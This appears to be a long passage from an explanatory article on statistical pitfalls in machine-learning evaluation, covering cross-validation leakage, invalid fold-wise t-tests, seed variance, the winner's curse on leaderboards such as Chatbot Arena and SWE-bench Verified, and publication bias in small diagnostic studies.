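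Both methods hold out one fold and run cross-validation on the remaining data. The tuning version uses the inner scores to select a setting and the outer scores to estimate performance. The version by Bates and colleagues selects nothing and uses the gap between inner and outer scores to calculate the margin of error. The first method removes the bias from tuning but doesn't provide a valid standard error, because the outer folds still depend on one another.

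Repeating the tuning version on a small dataset with different random folds can also give noticeably different results. Steinert, Ruf and colleagues (2024), in *A refined approach for evaluating small datasets via binary classification*, therefore recommend averaging several repetitions and adding a permutation test with shuffled labels. Averaging removes the effect of how the data happened to be split into folds, but not the effect of which 25 or 50 people happened to be in the dataset.

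### Choosing features before splitting

Suppose a study has 100 people, half of them with a disease, and 1,000 measurements that are just coin flips. A typical measurement will match the diagnosis in about 50 people, and the best of the 1,000 will match in about 66. If the researchers use all 100 people to pick that measurement before cross-validation, they will report an accuracy of about 66% even though the true accuracy is 50%, because the data from the people in the test folds were also used to select it. If they instead repeated the selection within each training set, the chosen measurement would match the diagnosis in about half of the unseen people.

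In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of such shortcuts on simulated samples of 20 to 1,000 cases, with 50 features of pure noise. They selected some of the features, tuned a classifier, and estimated its accuracy in five ways. When they selected features and tuned on the full data before cross-validating, the estimates were well above 50% in small samples and still too high at 1,000 cases. A separate test set and the tuning version of nested cross-validation both gave about 50% at every sample size.

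The other two methods moved only one of the steps inside the folds. When feature selection stayed outside, accuracy was significantly too high at every sample size. When only tuning stayed outside, the bias was much smaller, and was significant at 56% of the sample sizes for a support-vector machine and 2% for logistic regression, which had fewer settings to tune. Vabalas and colleagues caution that the larger bias from feature selection reflects their set-up, which relied heavily on it. In a further simulation with a real difference between the groups, the sound methods levelled off at about 77% accuracy, while the method with both steps outside the folds often reported 100% for samples below 60.

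Selecting features outside the folds does less harm on real data with few features. Roth measured the effect in AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The effect was negligible on typical datasets, which had a median of 18 features, but on 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, selection outside the folds raised AUC by 0.018 on average. Rescaling the features using the full data, a mistake that textbooks often warn about, changed AUC by no more than 0.005. The bias from feature selection therefore grows with the number of candidate features per case, which is large in genetics and brain imaging.

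### Comparing two models fold by fold

Cross-validating two models on the same folds gives ten pairs of scores, and researchers often apply a paired t-test to the differences. The test divides the average difference by its estimated standard error and assumes that the differences are independent. In May 2026, Zeng, Li and colleagues posted *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, which examines how common this practice is and how it affects results.

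A search of papers published from 2020 to 2025 in biomedical journals with an impact factor of at least 15 found 1,875 that compared models. More than half did not clearly report any test or interval for the comparison. In 210 papers, it was clear how the researchers had tested the fold results, and 204 of these (97%) used a method that assumed the results were independent. The share was no lower in journals with stricter statistical policies or in papers that shared their code.

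To measure the false positive rate, Zeng and colleagues built pairs of equally good models. They made two copies of a sample from a large dataset and scrambled the labels of the same share of items in both, choosing the items independently for each copy. The same algorithm has the same expected performance when trained on either copy, so a valid test at the 5% level should find a difference at most 5% of the time. They did this in 420 scenarios with handwritten digits, brain scans, forest types and metabolic networks.

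The paired t-test found a difference in about 19% of cases after one run of ten-fold cross-validation and in 77% after 30 repetitions with new random folds. Guides recommend repeating cross-validation because it makes the average score more stable, but the t-test then treats the 300 overlapping results as independent. With enough repetitions, the false positive rate approaches 100%.

A short calculation gives nearly the same rates. If any two of the $J$ differences have correlation $\rho$, their sample variance $S^2$ is too small by a factor of $1-\rho$ on average, and the variance of their mean is approximately

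$$S^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

The ordinary t-test sets $\rho$ to zero. The corrected resampled t-test, which Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003, sets it to the share of the data in each test fold, which is 0.1 for ten folds. This makes the standard error 1.45 times as large for one run and 5.9 times as large for 30. If $\rho$ were 0.1, the ordinary test would give false positives about 15% of the time after one run and 74% after 30. The simulated rates are slightly higher, which suggests that the true correlation was often above 0.1. Consistent with this, the corrected test's false positive rate still exceeded 5% in 44% of the scenarios with ten folds and 19% of those with five, though by much less than the ordinary test's. In a second kind of simulation, its rate did not exceed 5%.

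Zeng and colleagues' SHARP test estimates the correlation instead of assuming it. The test splits the data at random into two halves and runs cross-validation separately in each, which gives two average differences. The halves share no items, so these two numbers are independent, and half their squared difference is an unbiased estimate of their variance. The test repeats the split many times and estimates the correlation by comparing this variance with the scatter across repetitions. SHARP kept false positives at about 5% in nearly all scenarios, and its 95% intervals had 96% coverage. It detected real differences 28 percentage points more often than an older valid method, the 5×2 t-test.

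SHARP trains every model on less than half the data, and the better model at that size may not be the better one at full size. The corrected t-test is therefore a reasonable choice for small datasets, and it needs no extra training. The findings in the 204 papers may still be true even though the tests were invalid. A large difference would still be significant under a correct test, but nobody has yet rerun the comparisons to see how many are.

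### Random seeds and data splits

Training the same model twice on the same data often gives two different models. A neural network's initial weights and the order of its training items are random, and both depend on the seed. Many researchers therefore train with several seeds and report the mean and standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose five seeds give 79.2%, 79.6%, 80.0%, 80.4% and 80.8% on the same 500 test items. The mean is 80.0% and the standard deviation is 0.6 points, so a paper might report "80.0 ± 0.6". The 0.6 describes only how much the score on this test set varies between training runs. It leaves out the variation that would come from different test items, different training data or another round of tuning. If the models mostly get the same items right, the choice of items alone gives the mean a standard error of nearly 1.8 points, however many seeds the researchers try.

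Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared these sources of variation on five tasks involving images, text and molecules. They varied one source at a time, usually across 200 training runs. Resampling the data into new training and test sets caused the most variation, close to what the binomial formula predicts for the test set alone. Initial weights and data order each generally caused less than half as much variance, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as the initial weights. Researchers who varied only the seed therefore measured one of the smaller sources.

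Averaging over seeds has a limit for the same reason as averaging over folds. If $V$ is the variance of one run's score and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs that share a data split and hyperparameters, the mean of $k$ runs has variance

$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

As the number of runs $k$ grows, the variance of their average approaches $\rho V$ rather than zero, where $V$ is the variance of a single run and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 runs is about as precise as averaging two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found the same equivalence in the best case when they varied only the initial weights. When they varied everything except the hyperparameters, 100 runs were equivalent to between two and 100 independent ones, depending on the task. This took 21 hours of computing, whereas repeating the hyperparameter search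 for each run took 1,070 hours.

They therefore recommend varying as many sources of variation as the budget allows, including the data split. To call one algorithm better than another, they require evidence that it wins more than half of the paired runs and that its true share of wins could plausibly be above 75%. In simulations with 50 splits, this rule had a false positive rate of about 5% and missed about 30% of the improvements worth finding. Comparing single runs had a false positive rate of about 10% and missed about 75% of those improvements.

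Splitting a dataset again adds no new data, so even the average over all possible splits depends on which items the dataset happens to contain. Treating 50 splits as 50 independent experiments in a statistical test is therefore the same mistake as using the t-test on folds.

A researcher who trains with several seeds may also be tempted to report only the best result. Roth found that picking the best of ten seeds raised the reported AUC by 0.045 on average, two and a half times the effect of careless feature selection on the datasets with many features. The gain disappeared in datasets of 5,000 rows or more, where the scores were not noisy enough for the choice of seed to matter.

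## Why the best of several scores is too high on average

If a researcher trains a model with ten seeds and reports only the best score, that score will be too high on average, even though each of the ten scores is unbiased. The same thing happens when the best score is picked from several prompts, saved versions of a network or leaderboard entries. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated what the prize was worth. It can occur even if nobody cheats, looks at a test item or changes a model in response to a score.

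### The maximum of unbiased scores

Take $J$ models, all fixed before the test. Model $j$ has true performance $R_j$ and observed score $\hat{R}_j$, which is unbiased. Whatever items come up, the highest score is at least as high as the score of model $j$, so the same is true of their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat{R}_i\right]\geq\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{R}_j\right]=R_j\quad\text{for every } j$$

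The top score is never lower than the truly best model's score, so on average it is at least as high as that model's true performance. If luck sometimes gives another model a higher score than the best one, the average top score is strictly too high.

The highest score overstates the winner's own performance by at least as much as it overstates the best model's, because the winner cannot be better than the best model. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate these two biases in a study of experiments that compare several options, such as versions of a web page. The biases differ by the regret, which is the performance lost by choosing something other than the best option.

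Suppose two models have true accuracies of 82% and 80%, and each is tested on a separate set of 500 items. The better model scores higher about 79% of the time. The top score averages 82.3%, only 0.3 points above the better model's true accuracy. But the top-scoring model is sometimes the worse one, so its true accuracy averages 81.6%. Its score is therefore 0.7 points too high on average, and this is the error that matters to anyone who plans to use that model.

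### How fast the excess grows

The excess is largest when all the models are equally good. If their errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the probability that all $J$ scores lie below a given value is the probability for one score raised to the power $J$. Measured in standard errors, the expected excess is then

$$e_J=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,J\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{J-1}\,dx$$

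where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of it below $x$. This gives 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

If every model has a true accuracy of 80% and the test set has 500 items, the standard error of each score is 1.79 points. The best of 20 models is expected to score 1.87 standard errors above 80%, or about 83.3%, and the best of 100 about 84.5%. On a fresh test set, either of these models would be expected to score 80%.

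Going from 20 models to 100 adds only 1.2 points, because $e_J$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln J}$. A similar limit holds for any score between 0 and 1, even if the models' errors depend on one another. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality shows that $\mathbb{E}[e^{t(\hat{R}_j-R_j)}]\leq e^{t^2/8n}$ for each model and any positive $t$. The exponential of the largest error is no greater than the sum of all $J$ exponentials, so

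$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j(\hat{R}_j-R_j)\right]\leq\frac{\ln J}{t}+\frac{t}{8n}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $t=\sqrt{8n\ln J}$, where it equals $\sqrt{\ln J/(2n)}$. For 100 models and 500 items, the limit is 6.8 points, compared with the 4.5 points calculated above. Quadrupling the number of items halves both figures.

An ordinary confidence interval around the winning score doesn't correct this bias. For one fixed model with 80% accuracy, a 95% Wilson interval lies entirely above the true accuracy about 2.5% of the time. For the best of 20 independent scores, this happens about 38% of the time, so coverage falls to roughly 62%.

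### Shared mistakes and real differences in quality

As in a paired comparison, models tested on the same items share some of their luck. If every pair of item scores has correlation $\rho$, we can write the error of model $j$ as

$$\hat{R}_j-R_j=\mathrm{SE}\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,C+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_j\right)$$

Here $C$ is the shared luck and $E_j$ is luck that belongs to model $j$ alone. Both have mean zero and variance one. The shared part has no influence on who wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the individual part produces a winner's curse, and the expected excess shrinks to

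$$\mathrm{SE}\cdot\sqrt{1-\rho}\cdot e_J$$

Two models with 80% accuracy disagree on 32% of items if their mistakes are unrelated. If they disagree on 10%, the correlation is 0.69, and if they disagree on 5% it is 0.84. The expected top scores on 500 items are as follows:

| Equally good models | Unrelated mistakes | Each pair disagrees on 10% | Each pair disagrees on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.0% | 80.6% | 80.4% |
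| 10 | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 81.9% | 81.3% |
| 100 | 84.5% | 82.5% | 81.8% |

The excess is much smaller still when the models clearly differ in quality. If one of two models is better by $\Delta$, and $s$ is the standard error of the difference between their scores, the winner's score overstates its true performance by an average of $s\,\varphi(\Delta/s)$. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, give two examples with 500 items. With true accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5%, the winner's score is 1.25 points too high on average, and the worse model wins 43% of the time. With 50% and 60%, the bias is 0.008 points, because the better model almost always wins.

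### Choices inside one laboratory

Most of these comparisons happen before anyone outside sees a result. A developer might try five training settings, save five checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training) from each run, and test every checkpoint with four different prompts. If the resulting 100 candidates are equally good and each pair disagrees on 5% of 500 test items, the best score will be about 1.8 points too high on average. Real differences in quality between the candidates would lower that figure, and more disagreement would raise it.

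Keeping the test items secret makes no difference. An outside body could hold the items and return nothing but 100 accuracies, and the developer who quoted the highest would overstate it by just as much. Secrecy prevents leakage, but the derivation never assumed that the developer knew anything about the items. (Building new models in response to earlier scores can add to the bias.)

Choosing the best-scoring candidate is still sensible, because it is more likely to be good than one picked at random, but its score needs replacing. Researchers usually choose on a validation set and report only the chosen candidate's test score. Corrections for multiple comparisons, such as Holm's method, help to decide whether the chosen candidate is really better than the others, but they don't adjust its score.

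### Private variants on a public ranking

The same selection can happen on a public leaderboard if its operators let developers withdraw scores. Chatbot Arena, a ranking of language models that began in 2023, collects votes from users who enter a question, see the answers of two anonymous models and pick the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the outcome of a contest from the difference between two scores. On the scale that the Arena uses, model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability

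$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_j-s_i)/400}}$$

so a lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of the votes.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and found that some companies were testing several unreleased variants at once. They counted ten variants from Google, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. A company could publish the highest-scoring variant and never reveal the others. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

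They also tried it themselves, submitting two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The reported margins of error were about 21 points either way, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

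In simulations by Singh and colleagues, the best score rose with the number of variants, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the rise, about 100 points with ten variants in one place and about 50 points with 20 in another. The simulated variants also differed in true skill, so some of the rise comes from finding a better model, which is a legitimate reason to test several.

The experiment with identical copies gives a cleaner estimate of the part due to luck. If the margins are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points. Each variant is tested with different questions and voters, so the errors are nearly independent, and shared errors don't reduce the winner's curse. The best score among 27 identical variants would then be about 22 points too high on average. With three variants, the limit that Singh and colleagues suggest as an example, it would be about nine points too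 high.

This selection does not affect votes that arrive after the choice. If a released model keeps its private votes and they make up a quarter of its total, about a quarter of the excess due to luck remains. Discarding the private votes at release would remove all of it. Singh and colleagues instead ask the operators to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. Readers could then see how many attempts it took to get a top score, but that score would still be too high until new votes came in.

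### Correcting a whole leaderboard by resampling

A leaderboard with no hidden entries also picks a winner from noisy scores. Xu and colleagues estimate how much this inflates the top score, and the scores at other ranks, from the table of results itself. The table has one row per task and one column per model. With $N$ tasks, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw $m$ rows at random, putting each one back before the next draw, where $m$ is $N^{0.9}$ rounded down. For 500 tasks, $m$ is 268. Keeping the rows whole preserves the luck that models share.
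2. Rank the models by their scores on these rows.
3. For each rank, subtract the full-table score of the model that landed there from its score on the drawn rows. For first place, this shows how lucky the winner of the resample was.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences for each rank.
5. Multiply the averages by $\sqrt{m/N}$, because scores on fewer tasks are noisier.
6. Subtract the result from the score that stands at that rank in the real table.

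The ordinary bootstrap would draw all $N$ rows, and it corrects too little when models are tied. Two equally good models rarely get the same score. The gap between them is typically about one standard error, and the ordinary bootstrap treats it as a real difference in quality. The model that scored higher by chance in the real table therefore has an advantage in every resample. The other model outscores it too rarely, so the bootstrap underestimates how much selection inflates the best score. Adding tasks doesn't help, because the chance gap and the noise in the resamples shrink at the same rate.

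Smaller resamples are noisier, so the spurious lead matters less. For two equally good models, the correction recovers an average share of the true bias equal to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+m/N}}$$

The share recovered is 71% for the ordinary bootstrap, where $m=N$, and 81% when drawing 268 of 500 tasks. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues with true accuracies half a point apart, the default setting left 0.22 of 1.23 points uncorrected, so it removed 82%, close to the expected 81%. Drawing only 41 tasks would recover 96%, but such small resamples also make real differences harder to detect. With true accuracies of 50% and 60%, there is almost nothing to correct, yet the procedure subtracted 0.18 points with the default setting and 0.82 with 41 tasks.

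### Scores and ranks on SWE-bench Verified

Xu and colleagues applied the method to a February 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI now considers contaminated. The snapshot listed 173 entries tested on 500 tasks, each combining a language model with software that lets it work as an agent. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%. The estimated excess was 1.12 points for first place alone and 0.90 points averaged over the two tied places, so the corrected score is 78.3%.

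The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven may still be real improvements, because the previous record was also the highest of many scores and was inflated too, so part of the bias cancels when one record is subtracted from the other. A paired test of the two models on the same tasks would be better evidence of an improvement.

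The order of the entries also varies a lot across the same resamples. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the entry in third place came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues computed a rank interval for each entry by dropping the lowest 10% and the highest 10% of its ranks. The interval for both leaders runs from rank 1 to rank 6.

They then group entries into tiers. Starting from the top, each entry joins the current tier if at least one rank lies inside its interval and the interval of every entry already in the tier. Otherwise it starts a new tier. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier has 13 entries, whose intervals all contain rank 6. These entries need not be equally good. With 95% intervals instead of 80%, the top tier would have 24 entries.

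Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. They exceeded one point on seven benchmarks, and the top tier had more than one entry on 12. Six of the benchmarks show what the size of the correction depends on:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
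| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 5 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

The test with the largest correction has only 50 tasks. But the two Tau2 tests, which simulate customer service, have the same number of tasks and entries, and their corrections differ by a factor of 12. On Telecom, one model was clearly ahead and came first in 94% of the resamples, while on Retail, five of the seven models shared the top tier.

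Xu and colleagues estimate that, for a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified where the competing models' scores are equally close, reducing the best score's expected excess to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks, and reducing it to a quarter of a point would take about 10,000.

### How well the correction works, and what it leaves out

To check the method on real data, Xu and colleagues split the tasks of each benchmark in half at random, 200 times. They ranked the models on one half, calculated the correction from that half alone, and then looked up the winner's score on the other half. That score is unbiased because it played no part in the ranking. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the typical bias of the winning score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. (Half a benchmark produces a larger excess than the whole, by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$.)

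The correction's effect varied a good deal between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the bias from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, it reduced the bias from 7.83 to 3.22, which is still a large error. On Tau2 Telecom and the pooled LiveBench tasks, which both have a clear leader, it made the estimates slightly worse by lowering top scores that were barely inflated.

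The method's theory assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population and that the models fall into groups of exactly equal quality, with clear gaps between the groups. Real models are rarely exactly equal, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and the tasks of SWE-bench Verified may not be independent, because they come from only 12 software projects. Resampling whole projects instead of individual tasks gave almost the same correction for first place, 1.16 points instead of 1.12, but shrank the top tier from 13 entries to four. The corrected score is therefore less sensitive than the tiers to how tasks are grouped in resampling.

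The choice of $m$ is a matter of judgement. Replacing the exponent 0.9 with 0.4 would raise the correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified from 1.12 to 1.91 points. Xu and colleagues tried six exponents between 0.4 and 0.9, and 0.9 gave the smallest correction on all 14 benchmarks, so their published corrections are conservative.

Resampling cannot correct for selection that happened before the table existed. If a company tried 27 variants in private and submitted one, the table does not include the other 26 scores. Resampling also cannot correct for leaked tasks or for entries that developers tuned to the benchmark.

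### Sample splitting and shrinkage

The simplest correction is sample splitting, which means choosing the winner on one half of the items and reporting its score on the other half. Because the second half is not used to choose the winner, that score is unbiased, however many candidates there were.

Splitting the test set leaves 250 items for scoring instead of 500, which raises the standard error at 80% accuracy from 1.8 to 2.5 points. The choice of model also gets worse, because it uses only half the data. For the models with accuracies of 82% and 80%, the expected regret rises from 0.42 to 0.57 points. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two scores. But a different model may win on each half, and the average then doesn't estimate the accuracy of either one.

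Shrinkage pulls every score towards the average of all the models, on the grounds that an extreme score is probably extreme partly by luck. If $\mathrm{SE}$ is the standard error of a score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the models' true performances, the corrected score is

$$\bar{R}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\mathrm{SE}^2}\left(\hat{R}_j-\bar{R}\right)$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average score. Suppose the average is 78%, the winner has 83%, the standard error is 1.8 points and $\sigma$ is two points. The fraction is then 0.55, and the winner's corrected score is about 80.8%. In practice $\sigma$ has to come from the data, by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of the observed scores.

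Shrinkage uses all the items and reduces scatter, but it assumes that the models' true performances come from a common distribution. If one model really is far better than the others, shrinkage will make its estimated performance too low.

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on 100 artificial leaderboards, designed to resemble SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 472 tasks. Because they had set the true accuracies, they could measure the error of each corrected winning score. The last column of the table gives the typical total error, which is the square root of the average squared error. The scatter can be calculated from the other two columns. All figures are in percentage points.

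| Correction | Average error | Scatter | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.38 | 1.97 |
| Bootstrap with $m$ of $N$ tasks | +0.21 | 1.54 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.55 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage | +1.10 | 1.36 | 1.75 |
| Repeated sample splitting | +0.06 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Both bootstraps increase the scatter because they subtract least when the winner is far ahead, which is often due to luck. Shrinkage did not increase it, but removed only 22% of the bias, probably because the 173 models differed widely overall. That makes $\sigma$ large and the pull towards the average weak, even though the best models had similar scores.

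The sample splitting in this comparison ranks the models on all the tasks, estimates the bias from 200 random splits, rescales the estimate to the full number of tasks and subtracts it. A simpler method, splitting the 472 tasks just once, would remove the bias but leave a standard error of about 2.7 points for a winner near 78%, so its typical error would be larger than with no correction at all.

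Berman and colleagues also concluded, from simulated experiments with small groups of subjects, that no method is best for every purpose. When the options were equally good, cross-fitting left the least bias, while shrinkage estimated the winner's own performance with the smallest squared error. When one option was far better than the others, the uncorrected score did best. They recommend choosing the option with the highest score on all the data, whatever correction is later applied to its score.

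### Scoring the tuning procedure instead of the winner

Developers often let a program search for good prompts. It tries many on a set of example questions and returns the one that did best. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that the natural thing to evaluate is then the whole procedure of tuning and deploying. If $D$ is the set of examples and $\hat{a}(D)$ is the prompt that the search returns, the target is

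$$\theta=\mathbb{E}\left[\mu(W,\hat{a}(D))\right]$$

where $\mu(W,a)$ is the model's expected score on a new question $W$ with prompt $a$. The average runs over new questions, new sets of examples and the randomness of the search. It tells a company what to expect if it runs the same search on another occasion. The winner's own performance, by contrast, belongs to one particular prompt, and a company that has already settled on a prompt needs that figure.

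Their method, SIREN, starts when the search has finished:

1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts that the search retained. In the experiments there were six or ten.
2. Take a separate pool of questions that the search never used, and divide it at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with higher weights for better prompts.
4. Score the prompts on the second half and take the weighted average.
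5. Repeat this for ten random divisions and average the results.

A bootstrap then provides the interval. It accounts for both ways a question can affect the result, through the scores in step 4 and through the weights in step 3. The weights are gradual because a single question can flip a strict choice between two nearly tied prompts. In simulations of near-ties, 95% intervals based on a strict choice had coverage as low as 89.8%, while coverage with gradual weights stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

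Because the shortlist is frozen, SIREN estimates the average performance of the shortlist under these weights rather than exactly $\theta$. In the experiments, the weights were nearly equal. Each weight is proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the prompt's accuracy as a number between 0 and 1. If two prompts have accuracies of 30% and 20%, the better one gets a weight of only 52.5%. The result is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, although most developers would deploy its best prompt.

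In the main experiment, the researchers tuned prompts for 11 language models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. For mathematics prompts from a random search, the highest score on the evaluation pool was on average 3.06 points above the reference value, and SIREN's estimate was almost exactly right. But the reference was the performance of the weighted shortlist, so much of the 3.06 points may be the best prompt's real advantage over the average one.

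Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with its own target on fresh data, in 176 combinations of model, subject, search method and budget. The highest score was off by 0.22 points on average, and SIREN's estimate by 0.24. Each correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 165 of the 176 cases. With more than 1,000 evaluation questions and at most ten prompts, the winner's curse was too small for SIREN to improve on the highest score.

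SIREN needs a second pool of questions but uses it efficiently. For a prompt with 30% accuracy, a single split of the 1,251 mathematics questions would give a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 1.3 for the whole pool. Averaging over ten splits reduces this to about 1.4, because nearly every question then counts towards the score at least once. A developer who wants the accuracy of one chosen prompt can reduce the error further by choosing it on the tuning questions and scoring only that prompt on the whole pool.

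## Selective publication and the high accuracy of small studies

In published work on brain disorders, reported accuracy tends to fall as sample size grows, even though training on more data should improve a classifier or at worst leave it unchanged. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025) set out to explain this trend in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*. Their data include 31 studies that used brain scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Reported accuracy averaged 93.5% in the ten studies with at most 50 participants and 84% in the eight with more than 200. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* found correlations between sample size and accuracy of −0.41 for established schizophrenia and −0.59 for first-episode psychosis.

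Sampling error alone cannot explain this, so either the low scores go missing, or something raises the scores of small studies.

### What a publication threshold does to the average

Low scores go unpublished if researchers don't submit them or journals reject them. Suppose many teams each build a classifier with a true accuracy of 70%, and a team publishes only if it scores at least 72%. If every team tests on 50 people, 45% of them publish, and their scores average 75.8%. If every team tests on 1,000 people, only 9% publish, and their scores average 72.6%. A reader would see accuracy fall by three points as studies grow, although all the classifiers are equally good.

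Unlike the winner's curse, the bias from selective publication doesn't grow with the number of competing teams. Ten times as many teams would produce ten times as many papers, with the same average reported accuracy.

In reality, large studies with modest accuracies are published, so the publication threshold is probably lower for them. If every large study were published, their average accuracy would be the correct 70%, and the downward trend would be steeper.

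### The model of Saidi and colleagues

Saidi and colleagues describe the score that a team with $n$ participants gets, before anyone decides whether to publish it, as

$$y_n^{*}=A+\alpha n^{\beta}+w_n,\qquad w_n\sim\mathcal{N}\left(\frac{\zeta}{\sqrt{n}},\ \frac{c^2}{n}\right)$$

The first two terms are the learning curve, which gives true accuracy at each sample size. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are negative, so the curve rises with $n$ and levels off at $A$, the accuracy that unlimited data would allow. The last term, $w_n$, is bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of $c/\sqrt{n}$. Its average is $\zeta/\sqrt{n}$ instead of zero, to allow for overfitting to the test set. A team publishes only if its score reaches a threshold $\gamma_n$, which falls as $n$ grows and is unknown to anyone outside the team.

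One of their simulated cases has $A=0.78$, $\alpha=-1.24$, $\beta=-0.76$, $\zeta=0.45$ and $c=0.5$. Adding a threshold of 78% at both sample sizes, to keep the arithmetic simple, gives these averages:

| | 50 participants | 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 71.7% | 77.3% |
| Average score with overfitting | 78.0% | 78.8% |
| Average published score | 83.7% | 79.6% |

True accuracy rises by almost six points. Overfitting hides nearly all of the rise, and selection then turns it into a fall.

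### Why ordinary regression fails, and what truncated regression does

Ordinary least squares fits the curve that minimises the squared distances to the published points. This works if the errors average zero at every sample size. Selective publication makes the average error positive, especially for small studies, so the fitted curve slopes downwards as sample size increases. Adding more papers selected in the same way would make the estimated curve more precise but would not remove this bias.

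Truncated regression looks for a curve that would produce the published points once the scores below the threshold had disappeared. The expected published score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y_n\mid y_n>\gamma_n\right]=A+\alpha n^{\beta}+\frac{\zeta}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{\varphi(z_n)}{1-\Phi(z_n)}$$

where $z_n$ is the distance from the average unfiltered score up to the threshold, in standard deviations, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ describe the standard bell curve as before. The last term is the contribution of selection.

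The spread of the published accuracies helps to show how much is missing, because removing the lower half of a bell curve reduces its variance to 36% of the original. Saidi and colleagues therefore search for parameters that match the average and variance of the published accuracies. For the unknown publication threshold, they use the lowest published accuracy at neighbouring sample sizes. They calculate confidence intervals by resampling the studies 10,000 times.

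Reconstructing unseen results makes an estimate less precise. If half the scores are missing and the noise level is known, the standard error of the reconstructed average is about 1.7 times what the same number of unfiltered scores would give, and it is larger if the noise level must also be estimated from the data. Meta-Research Center's *Low(er) precision of estimators of selection models* describes the same loss of precision in ordinary meta-analysis. In one of its examples, correcting for selection moves an estimated effect from 0.25 to −0.12 and raises its standard error from 0.1 to 0.3.

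### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Saidi and colleagues used their own model to generate scores for 100 imaginary teams at each sample size from 20 to 1,000, then discarded the scores below a threshold. The method recovered curves close to the true ones, which shows that the fitting works when the model is correct.

The second experiment was more realistic. Twenty teams trained real classifiers on artificial data with ten features. Each team selected features on the full dataset, which leaks information about the test items, then trained on 70% of the data and tested on the rest. Only scores above a threshold counted as published. The estimated curves again agreed closely with the true ones, which the researchers had measured without leakage or selection. But this experiment also imposed a sharp threshold, so it could not show whether real publication works that way.

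In the third experiment they applied the method to published studies and, where they could, compared the estimated limit $A$ with a later large study. Saidi and colleagues report these limits, with 95% intervals:

| Patients compared with healthy people | Estimated limit | Later large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, brain scans | 88% (84% to 96%) | 91%, 85,721 scans |
| Schizophrenia, brain scans | 73% (70% to 81%) | 80%, 1,100 people |
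| Autism, brain scans | 87% (80% to 93%) | 75%, 1,026 people |
| Autism, various kinds of data | 72% (65% to 77%) | |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), brain scans | 59% (50% to 68%) | |
| Alzheimer's, speech | 79% (75% to 83%) | |
| Other cognitive impairment, speech | 76% (71% to 86%) | |

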